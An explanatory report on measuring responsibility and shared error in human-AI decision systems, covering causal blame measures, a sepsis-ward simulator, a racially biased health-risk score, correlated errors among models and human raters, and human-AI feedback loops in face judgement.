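The choice of variables can change the result. If the clerk confirms the refusal in the afternoon and the check on loan types runs only overnight, the wrong loan type has a degree of responsibility of 0. The system's mistake has degree 1, because the analyst may keep the overnight check inactive, as it actually was, and the refusal then depends only on the mistake. One could object that this means imagining a check that lets a wrong loan type through. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same objection in an example where two children throw rocks at a bottle, and they allow analysts to exclude such unreasonable possibilities. With this possibility excluded, the mistake has degree 1/2. An analyst who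 left the timing out of the model would give both faults 1/2, although the wrong loan type had no effect.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the party believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10 if he thinks every rifle is equally likely to have it.

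The same calculation works for the clerk. She believes that 4% of the system's refusals are wrong. She thinks she alone could prevent half of these, and that the other half contain a second fault that would be enough for a refusal. Her blame for confirming a refusal is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.03. If she had read a pilot report that put the figure at 40% for the self-employed, her blame would be 0.30. The formula can also use what she should have known instead of what she believed. Chockler and Halpern point out that their definitions omit intentions and the alternatives open to the party, both of which matter morally. The degree of responsibility still matches intuition fairly well. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews experiments in which it predicted people's judgements better than a simple counterfactual test did.

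Unlike the previous two measures, the *Shapley value* from cooperative game theory divides a total, such as the compensation for a wrong refusal, among the parties. Each party's share is the change it makes to the result when the parties are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

In another hypothetical case, a fault in the system alone raises the bank's error rate by 10 percentage points, a fault in the clerk's work alone raises it by 4, and both together raise it by 28. The system's fault adds 10 points if it comes first and 28 − 4 = 24 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 17. The clerk's fault adds 4 if it comes first and 28 − 10 = 18 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 11. The two values always sum to the combined effect, here 28.

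Fourteen of the 28 points occur only when both faults are present, and the Shapley value assigns seven of them to each party. This split is a reasonable convention, but no observation could show that each party caused exactly half of an effect that required both faults. For the carpenter's refusal, the Shapley value gives each fault 1/2 in both rows of the table above, so unlike Chockler and Halpern's measure, it does not distinguish between them.

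### Grading essays and reading X-rays

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to the Shapley value because a party that does more of the work may get more of the blame. They start instead from a decision to use an AI at all. An action is blameworthy to the extent that it raises the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative:

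blameworthiness = max{0, P(error with the mixed system) − P(error with humans only)}

They allow a discount if the mixed system is cheaper, but report their figures without one.

Their first test uses letters by eighth-grade students arguing that computers help or harm society. In the original data, two people scored each essay from 1 to 6, and the final score was the sum if the two scores were equal or adjacent. An expert settled larger disagreements. Qi and colleagues replaced one of the two people with GPT-4 and added its score to the other person's. They compared the results with the correct scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.478, so they report a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522.

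Kappa is not a probability, so this doesn't mean that the AI raised the probability of a wrong grade by 52 percentage points. Subtracting kappa from 1 also treats the all-human system as never wrong. That is true by definition if the "correct" score is the one the two people gave, as appears to be the case. The remaining person's score is then usually part of both the result and the standard, so most of the disagreement must be between GPT-4 and the person it replaced. The comparison can't show which of those two misjudged an essay. GPT-4 and the human grader also never see each other's scores, so this system is not a decision loop.

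The second test is closer to a loop. An AI reads chest X-rays for pneumonia, decides alone when it is confident, and flags uncertain cases for a doctor. Qi and colleagues call an error *avoidable* if it would not have occurred with a human deciding every case, and *inevitable* if it would still have occurred. They also separate inevitable errors by whether the AI flagged the case.

A small neural network served as the AI, and a stronger one took the doctor's place. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.896 to 0.831 with the mixed system.

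| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible under the rule | Would the stand-in for the doctor have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging | Yes |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging | No |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The human | No |

Qi and colleagues measured the counts in the second column on these two networks, but they stipulated the assignments in the third, as the last two rows show. In both rows, the stronger network would have given the same wrong answer, yet responsibility falls on the AI's side in the first and the human's in the second. Qi and colleagues concede that it may seem odd to hold the AI responsible for the 83 unflagged errors, since a flag would have changed nothing. They reply that a responsible AI should always consider asking for help, and that they are judging it by this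 standard rather than by its actual effect.

This is a defensible standard, but it concerns duty, not cause. Du and Chen's audit would report the missing flag as a breach and separately note that it made no difference. One could also argue that, because human ability limits the whole system, the human should answer for all 85 inevitable errors. The human would then be responsible for 54% of the 158 errors, compared with 1% under the actual rule. The experiment can't show which rule is better, because both fit the same counts.

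The rule also handles induced errors badly. A doctor who would have been right alone might see the AI's wrong reading of a flagged X-ray and adopt it. Under the definitions, this error is avoidable, and the AI and the designer are responsible on the ground that a flag would have prevented it, even though the AI did flag the X-ray. As Qi and colleagues describe the test, the stronger network takes over flagged images, so it could not have been misled this way.

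Errors classed as "inevitable" can also come from a shared assumption. Qi and colleagues attribute these errors to unusual images that were difficult for both networks. If both networks were trained on the same images, they may also have learned the same misleading pattern, such as a mark that one hospital's machine leaves on its films. A doctor trained elsewhere might have read some of the 85 correctly.

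### One wrong treatment on the simulated ward

On a hospital ward, a clinician who overrules an AI changes the patient's condition, which changes what the AI recommends later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a simulator of sepsis treatment. The simulator tracks four vital signs and whether the patient has diabetes. In each round, the AI recommends one of eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and mechanical ventilation. The clinician accepts the recommendation or substitutes another treatment. The AI and clinician succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

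The clinician is also a program. Triantafyllou and colleagues trained it on the simulator's true probabilities, and trained the AI on slightly inaccurate ones that made antibiotics look more effective and vasopressors less effective. The AI therefore recommends vasopressors less often than the clinician would. A single trust parameter sets how often the clinician accepts the AI's choice, whatever the patient's condition.

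A different recommendation might have saved the patient for two reasons: because it was the better treatment, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. To isolate the clinician's part, Triantafyllou and colleagues compare the actual record with two simulated histories:

1. The AI makes the other recommendation and everyone responds naturally. The program notes what the clinician does.
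2. The AI makes the same recommendations as in the record, but the clinician acts as in the first simulated history.

The *clinician-specific effect* is the difference in outcome between the second simulated history and the record. Repeating the procedure with the roles exchanged gives an AI-specific effect. Analysts don't have to choose between holding the other party's actions fixed and letting that party respond, because the method computes both and measures the difference.

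They then searched failed treatments for AI actions where an alternative would have raised the chance of success by more than 80 percentage points. At a trust level of 0.6, nearly 40% of these actions also had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. Much of the benefit of a better recommendation could therefore have come through the clinician's reactions. When trust was complete, the clinician-specific effect fell to zero, as expected, because a fully trusting clinician never intervenes.

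*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the same ward to divide up the whole effect of one action. In its main example, the AI recommends antibiotics with ventilation at step 10, the clinician does not overrule it, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had overruled the AI and given antibiotics with vasopressors, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding.

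This effect reaches the outcome in two ways. The patient's body responds to the different treatment, and the clinician and the AI make different decisions later. A hybrid history separates them:

| History | Treatment the patient receives at step 10 | Later decisions | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record | Ventilation | As in the record | 0% |
| Hybrid | Ventilation | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 37.4% |
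| Full change | Vasopressors | Those that would have followed vasopressors | 82% |

The later decisions account for 37.4 points (45.6%) of the effect, and the patient's condition accounts for the other 44.6 points (54.4%). The two parts always sum to the total by construction.

The patient's share is 54.4% when the calculation changes the later decisions first, but the opposite order could give a different share. In that order, the hybrid has a patient who receives vasopressors while everyone's later decisions stay as they were. Triantafyllou and colleagues show in another environment that the effect measured this way and the effect of the later decisions need not add up to the total.

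The Shapley value then splits the 45.6% between the two decision-makers, assigning about 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's later decisions and about 19.1% to the clinician's. The Shapley value is needed because the clinician-specific and AI-specific effects, measured separately, do not add up to their joint effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments, the discrepancy was as large as 95%.

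Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using these figures to assign blame. A clinician should be able to foresee how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI will respond. If the AI's later responses don't count against the clinician, the clinician gets 54.4% + 19.1% = 73.5% of the blame for the decision at step 10.

They also divide the patient's share among the later steps, according to how much knowing what happened at each step would reduce uncertainty about the effect. Nearly all of the share goes to the patient's condition at step 13, three steps after the decision. An investigator with limited time should therefore try to establish what condition the patient would have been in at that step.

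A hospital could easily misread the 73.5%. The AI recommended the wrong treatment at step 10, but the calculation starts with the clinician's decision to let that recommendation stand. The remaining 26.5% covers only how the AI would have acted afterwards, not its bad recommendation. Assessing the recommendation would require changing it and rerunning the whole analysis.

In a simpler experiment in the same paper, a language model instructed two software agents to collect coloured objects and deliver them. Triantafyllou and colleagues first made one agent pick up a green object against its instructions. In a second run, they made the language model instruct it to do so. The effect on the total reward was the same. In the first run, part of the effect came through the surroundings and part through the agent's later actions. In the second, all of it came through the agents' responses, mainly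 those of the agent that followed the instruction. If the green object had been the wrong choice, an investigator could have traced the same loss to the agent or to its instructions, depending on which one the analysis changed.

### How much the human decides over many cases

A hospital deciding how to set up a ward is planning for future cases, not explaining a particular error. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) want a measure that designers and regulators can use, and their main example is autonomous weapons. They reject the 1/(1 + *k*) measure for this because it applies to one known set of past actions, while a designer needs an average over future cases that involve chance.

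Their measure uses *entropy*, written H, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. An event as unpredictable as a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain event has zero. For the bank, human responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about the clerk's decision *D* that remains once the system's recommendation *M* is known:

responsibility = H(*D* given *M*) / H(*D*)

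If the clerk always confirms, the recommendation fully predicts the decision, and her responsibility is zero. Suppose instead that the system recommends approval for half of all files and the clerk overrules approvals and refusals equally often, so that H(*D*) is one bit. If she overrules 1% of recommendations, her responsibility is 8%. If she overrules 10%, it is 47%. The measure rises quickly because a few unpredictable interventions account for much of an observer's uncertainty about the decision.

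Douer and Meyer use this to test the common promise that a human will stay in the loop. They find that human responsibility is often low even when the human formally has major functions. For weapons, they conclude that general policies of keeping a human in the loop are misleading. Someone who receives all their information through the system and cannot check it contributes little.

The measure counts influence, whether good or bad. A clerk who tosses a coin for every file has a responsibility of 100%, because the recommendation no longer predicts the decision, while a careful clerk who seldom finds a mistake may score 8%. The measure also can't attribute a single error, since it depends only on the overall pattern of decisions. Using it requires knowing how often each combination of recommendation and decision occurs, and these frequencies have to be stable. Douer and Meyer acknowledge that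 real systems may not meet this condition and advise treating the numbers with caution, but they argue that varying the assumptions will still often reveal how meaningful the human's role is.

They also ran two laboratory experiments, reported in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), in which people classified items with the help of an automated system. They controlled how well the person and the system could each tell the items apart, and the penalty for each kind of mistake. They calculated how much responsibility an ideal participant would take, then compared it with how much the participants actually took and how much they thought they had.

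On average, measured responsibility was close to the ideal value in most cases, and participants judged their own contribution quite accurately. With one system, they took on much more responsibility even though it was far better at classifying than they were, as the model had predicted. Ability determines the division of responsibility when the person and the system use the same threshold for raising an alarm. If their thresholds differ, for example because the system's designer worried more about false alarms than the user does, the user has good reason to depart from a better system's advice.

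These participants could learn how good each system was, and they worked on a simple task with known costs. A clinician with a new AI may have neither advantage. Even people who accurately judge their average influence can't tell from that whether they caused a particular error.

### When nobody knows the equation for the human

The main weakness of the causal models is that using them requires knowing how the person would have acted in situations that never arose. To compute a counterfactual history, Triantafyllou and colleagues have to work out what each decision-maker would do at every new state of the patient, and they repeat this for 100 sampled histories. This is often manageable for software, which can be run on each new state, but a real clinician's decisions can't be replayed in this way. A hospital estimating them from past cases might have few that resemble the one under investigation.

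*Agent-Specific Effects* tests how much a bad estimate matters, using a game in which six agents try to spread out evenly over a network. Triantafyllou and colleagues built the game, so they knew the true effects. The results remained fairly accurate when their estimate of how often each agent acts at random was off by up to 5 percentage points. But the estimate could be off by much more for a clinician whose attention varies with tiredness or with how much danger the patient is in. The simulated clinician's trust never varies, so the simulation leaves out the kind of behaviour that automation bias involves.

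Even a perfect estimate of behaviour cannot rule out a clerk who opens the invoices only after a "do not approve". To exclude this clerk, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*, which means that each variable's possible values have a fixed order and a higher value of the hidden condition never leads to a lower value of the variable. In the bank example, where refusal ranks below approval, the hidden conditions that lead to a loan after one recommendation must then include all those that lead to a loan after the other. This makes the contrary clerk impossible, so the carpenter's 86% is the only answer.

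They defend the assumption by arguing that a model can satisfy it no matter how often patients recover or clinicians overrule the AI. But this also means that no such frequencies could show the assumption to be false. For treatments and vital signs, the analyst has to choose the order of the values, and treatments such as antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation have no natural order.

In the game with a known answer, using the wrong order led to substantial errors. On the ward, where nobody knows the true causal model, Triantafyllou and colleagues tried five other randomly chosen orders and found similar patterns each time. This supports their general results, such as the decline in the clinician's share as trust rises, more than it supports a figure like 73.5%, because averages over thousands of actions can stay the same while individual cases change. The researchers acknowledge that real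 situations often violate such assumptions and call for more empirical studies before the method is used to hold people accountable. They also suggest replacing single figures with ranges.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, compute such ranges for a single decision-maker. They allow for uncertainty from estimating frequencies with limited data, and from the many causal models that fit the same frequencies. More data reduces only the first kind. In a test where an agent crosses a grid, the true average reward of the best strategy was 333. With 10,000 recorded paths, the range for this reward was 183 to 398 on average. With a million paths, it was 241 to 389. With the frequencies known exactly, it was still 249 to 387.

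Lally and colleagues then look for the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have achieved a chosen result on average, even under the least favourable model in the range. In one run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action would have kept it out of the fire in most cases, but it would have needed two changes to have a good chance of reaching its goal. The number of decisions that count as mistakes therefore depends on the chosen result. In a version of the sepsis ward with one decision-maker, more patients recovered and fewer died as the method allowed more changes.

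They also tried using only one popular causal model, Gumbel-max, instead of covering all of them. It often underestimated how many actions had to change. An investigator who relied on it might conclude that one different decision would have prevented the bad outcome when this was true only under that model. The comparison required too much computation to run for the sepsis ward, so they do not know how large the difference would be there.

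The ranges still depend on assumptions. One is that seeing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and another likewise excludes results that seem unintuitive. Without these assumptions, the range for a probability is often 0 to 100%. Lally and colleagues also model only one decision-maker, whose actions the investigator can set. On a ward with a clinician and an AI, uncertainty about how the clinician would respond to a different recommendation would widen the range further.

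## A health-risk score: an assumption that the model and its users shared

A causal model needs a measure of the outcome. The ward simulator recorded whether each patient survived, but a real hospital has to choose its own measure. If the AI and the staff rely on the same wrong measure, checking one against the other won't reveal the mistake.

Many US health systems used a commercial risk score with this problem, as Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues showed in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The score helps hospitals choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. The software uses a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%. If a patient's score was lower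 but above the 55th percentile, their primary care doctor received information from the patient's records and considered whether the programme would help.

The software's stated goal was to predict health needs, but its designers trained it to predict spending. They assumed that spending reflects need, and so did the hospitals that used the score to find the sickest patients. This was normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted costs.

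### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, including their scores, later costs, diagnoses and laboratory results. The score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5%, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

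The health of Black and white patients differed much more. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney disease and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients may reduce the care that Black patients receive. An accurate forecast of spending therefore ranked a Black patient below an equally sick white patient, although the software did not use race as an input.

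Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on access to the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. In the simulation, the Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new predictors in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each predictor ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

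| Prediction target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, so most of the problem probably came from the target rather than the training method or the input data. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

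The manufacturer and the hospitals both treated spending as a measure of need, so this counts as a shared assumption. If the manufacturer had sold the score only as a budget forecast and hospitals had misread it, the error would have been an interaction fault, like the clerk's misreading of "do not approve".

### Why comparing the doctors with the score was not enough

The doctors could have corrected the score, and they had information about their patients that the score did not include. Yet 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. If it had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic illness at each score level, 26.9% would have been Black.

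These figures reflect administrative rules for enrolment as well as the doctors' judgement. A doctor would have found the fault hard to see, because she considered one patient at a time, and only patients whose scores were high enough for a referral. She could not see that white patients with the same score were healthier on average.

Comparing the score with the doctor's decision could not show whether the model, the doctor or a shared assumption caused the error, as a hypothetical pair of patients illustrates. A white man and a Black woman each have five chronic illnesses, but his care will cost $10,000 next year and hers will cost $8,200.

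1. The software predicts both costs correctly and ranks him higher.
2. The doctor follows the ranking and enrols him but not her.
3. A year later, the hospital compares the predictions with the actual costs. They match, so it finds no model error.
4. The hospital compares the doctor's decision with the score. They also match, so it finds no human error.
5. Someone counts the patients' illnesses and finds that they were equally sick. Only now does the record contain a contradiction.

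The fault could have gone undetected even if the doctor had disagreed with the score. If she had insisted that the woman needed the place more, the hospital would have checked the costs a year later, found that the woman had cost less, and concluded that the software was right. In the logical diagnosis of the carpenter's loan, too, the false premise became a possible cause of the error only because somebody learned from outside the file that he had no debts.

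### Finding a third measure

The general test for a shared assumption is to compare both parties' decisions with a measure of the outcome that neither used. At the hospital, that measure was chronic illness. Some doctors may have considered it for individual patients, but neither the software's designers nor the hospital had checked the score against it.

A third measure helps only if it does not have the same fault as the first two. The count of chronic illnesses may partly share that fault, because a patient has to see a doctor to be diagnosed. Black patients in the study averaged 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.94, although the Black patients were sicker. If some of their illnesses went undiagnosed, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. Laboratory results are a further check because a blood sugar level does not depend on what a doctor wrote in the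 record, but somebody still has to order the test.

Software can help compare possible measures. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the three outcomes in the table above and reports that about 1,000 patients are enough to identify the least biased outcome. But AEquity can only compare outcomes that somebody thought to record.

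The programme is supposed to go to the patients who would benefit most, and the hospital also assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems make this assumption, which counting illnesses could not test. Some patients may be too sick for extra appointments to help much, yet costs, doctors' decisions and illness counts could all favour enrolling them. Testing the assumption would require comparing similar patients inside and outside the programme, ideally with places assigned at random.

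### How often two judges are wrong together

When investigators know the right answers to a sample of cases, they can measure how well two judges check each other. Let *p* be the share of cases that one judge gets wrong and *q* the share that the other gets wrong. Then

P(both wrong) = *p*·*q* + φ·√(*p*(1 − *p*)·*q*(1 − *q*))

The first term is the overlap expected if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap due to the correlation between the errors, φ (phi). φ is 0 if one judge's errors don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases. The formula follows from the definition of φ as the extra overlap, P(both wrong) − *p*·*q*, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no variable with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)).

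The correlation between two judges' errors can matter more than either judge's error rate. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of judges who err on 10% and 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both err on 0.5% of cases. But both could err on as many as 5%, if the weaker judge catches none of the better one's mistakes.

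Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provide real figures from 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. They took the most common answer among three paid raters as the human committee's answer. Without assistance, the committees were right on 62.5% of the questions. Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The error rates are therefore 0.375 and 0.347, and the correlation was about 0.41:

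0.375 × 0.347 + 0.41 × √(0.375 × 0.625 × 0.347 × 0.653) = 0.130 + 0.094 ≈ 0.225

An ideal chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either side has it, fails only when both are wrong. This makes it possible to check the formula against the reported results:

| | Both wrong | Accuracy of an ideal chooser |
|---|---|---|
| If errors were independent | 13.0% | 87.0% |
| Formula with φ = 0.41 | 22.5% | 77.5% |
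| Reported | 22.0% | 78.0% |

The remaining half-point difference may arise because the correlation appears to come from a subset of the questions. The overlap in errors lowers the ceiling by nine points to 78.0%, which is still well above what either side achieved alone. In practice, though, Shi and colleagues found that even the best rule for choosing between the two answers did slightly worse than the better side alone, on average across 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings.

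Pairing a model with another model would have helped less than pairing it with humans. The errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, and someone who always chose the better of their two answers would have been right on 74.9% of the subset, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% when choosing between a model's answers and humans' answers.

This advantage shrank in a group of raters who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%, but accuracy on the questions that Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. By the same arithmetic, the raters and Sonnet were both wrong on about 28% of the questions, and the correlation between their errors was about 0.6, roughly the same as that between the two models' errors. Shi and colleagues did not establish that they had assigned raters to the groups at random, so other differences between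 the groups may have contributed.

### Programs and models that fail on the same inputs

Engineers had assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two will rarely fail on the same input. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

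Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested "gold" program. Six versions never failed, and all the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the versions failed independently, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once.

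Some of the common faults were false assumptions. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when they do, but handled only one of these cases. In one pair of versions with this fault, the first failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which the second failed.

The gold program was the third measure in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They acknowledged that a fault shared by all 28 programs would have gone unnoticed, though they thought this very unlikely. The correlation formula has the same limitation, because using it requires knowing which answers are wrong. If the hospital had used later spending as its answer key, it would have recorded few errors by the score and missed all the important ones.

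Separately developed language models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two of 71 models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give one third. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. (These correlations are for the size and direction of errors in probability estimates, so they are not directly comparable with φ.)

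A vote among models may then help little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing models from different families does not solve this problem. With one method for reading a model's judgement from its internal activity, errors correlated less across families (0.26) than within them (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly.

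They also propose a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Two models separately judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error. Suppose both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, because at least one model rejects the true claim. It would do little to detect an assumption like the hospital's, which the software applied consistently to every patient.

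### Hard cases or a shared assumption?

Two judges can make many of the same errors without sharing any false premise. Suppose half of a set of questions are easy and half are hard. Each judge gets 5% of the easy questions and 65% of the hard ones wrong, and their errors are independent within each half. Each judge is then wrong on 35% of all the questions. If their errors were also independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 12.3% of the questions. Instead, both are wrong on 0.3% of the easy questions and 42.3% of the hard ones, or 21.3% overall. The correlation between their errors is 0.40, almost the same as Shi and colleagues found between human committees and models. The questions in that study came from eight datasets of differing difficulty, so hard questions could explain much of that correlation.

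An investigator can look for this by calculating the correlation separately for questions of similar difficulty. In the example, it would fall to zero within each half. A correlation that remains is better evidence of a common cause, but other judges should estimate the difficulty. If those judges hold the same false premise, the questions it affects will look hard for everyone, and the correction will remove the effect that the investigator wants to find.

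The wrong answers themselves are further evidence, because judges who share a misconception should choose the same one, while judges who are guessing at a hard question should choose different ones. On the Colombian legal questions, models that were wrong on the same question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. But a badly worded question can also make one wrong option attractive to everyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses the other models to estimate a baseline for how often wrong answers to each question coincide, and counts only the agreement above it. This correction has the same weakness as the one for difficulty, since a misconception common to all the models becomes part of the baseline.

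The answer key or the format of the test can also make errors seem shared. If the key is wrong, two judges who agree on the right answer both seem to err. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors on estimation questions, then audited the key. The audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly having wrong answers, too few to explain most of the correlation. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found a pattern across 24 models' results that might have looked like common gaps in knowledge. When Ali moved the answer options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions. It came mainly from one small model's preference for certain letters.

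Two judges may also make the same errors because one influences the other, as probably happened with the raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions. Collecting each judge's answers before either sees the other's rules this out. The next case is about this kind of influence.

The most direct test is to change the suspected premise and keep everything else the same. Obermeyer and colleagues did this by training the same kind of predictor on illness instead of costs. The change moved many Black patients into the top group, more than it would have if hard cases had been the only problem. The equivalent test for human judges is to give the corrected premise to a randomly chosen group and see whether they stop making the error.

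A low correlation does not rule out a shared assumption either. Four of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, because their programmers wrongly assumed that the two comparisons were equivalent at the computer's limited precision. This fault made each of the four fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

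## Judging faces in a loop: when each side's error comes from the other

When an AI system learns from people's answers and people then learn from the system's, both may make the same error with no sign of where it came from. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) traced such an error by using different people at each stage and measuring the bias each time it passed between people and the system.

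First, 50 people each judged 100 sets of 12 faces. Each set appeared for half a second, and participants said whether its faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made the faces by blending sad and happy expressions in known proportions, so they knew the right answer independently of the participants' judgments. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new sets.

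Finally, 50 new people judged 150 sets alone and another 300 with the network. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. The main measure was their first answer. They could not have copied the network's answer before seeing it, so any change in their first answers reflects what they had learned from earlier sets.

| Who judged | "More sad" answers |
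|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| Later users, before meeting the network | 49.9% |
| Later users, average with the network | 56.3% |
| Later users, last 50 sets with the network | 61.4% |

### Why the network amplified a small bias

A network trained to predict people's answers does best by always giving the likelier one. In a hypothetical 100 sets, the first group might have answered like this:

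| Sets | Number | People's "more sad" answers | Network's "more sad" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35 | 28 | 35 |
| Clearly happy | 35 | 9 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 30 | 16 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 53 | 65 |

The network corrects people's mistakes in both directions on the clear sets, but it turns a slight majority into a unanimous answer on the ambiguous ones. A majority vote among many people would do the same, so collecting more opinions on each set would not have removed the bias.

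If this explanation is right, the same small bias should grow more when the training answers are less consistent. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on different answers:

| Training answers | Their bias towards "more sad" | Network's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct, except for 3% switched to "more sad" | 3 points | 3 points |
| The first group's | 3 points | 15 points |
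| Random, but 53% "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

In the last row, the faces contain no information about the answers, so the network does best by answering "more sad" every time. The first group's answers fall between the extremes, since only 63% were correct. The amplification therefore depended on the people's inconsistency as well as on the network.

### What later users learned, and from whom

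To test whether people would pass on the bias in the same way, the researchers replaced the network with 50 people who studied the first group's answers and then judged new sets. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more than the first group. Another 50 people then saw the second group's answers and developed no significant bias.

The network's answers were more biased than these people's, and users knew that the network's answers came from an AI. Two more groups of 50 received false labels to separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives each group's average increase in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

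| | Told that a person gave the answers | Told that an AI gave the answers |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | 0.85 | 2.49 |
| Network's answers | 3.85 | 6.40 |

The network's answers raised the bias by 3.00 points when they were labelled as human, and the AI label raised it by 1.64 points when the answers came from humans. Together they raised it by 5.55 points, which is 0.91 more than the sum of the separate effects, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The label had a larger effect on whether people changed an answer after a disagreement. They changed it 33% of the time when they knew the network was an AI and 17% of the time when they thought it was a person.

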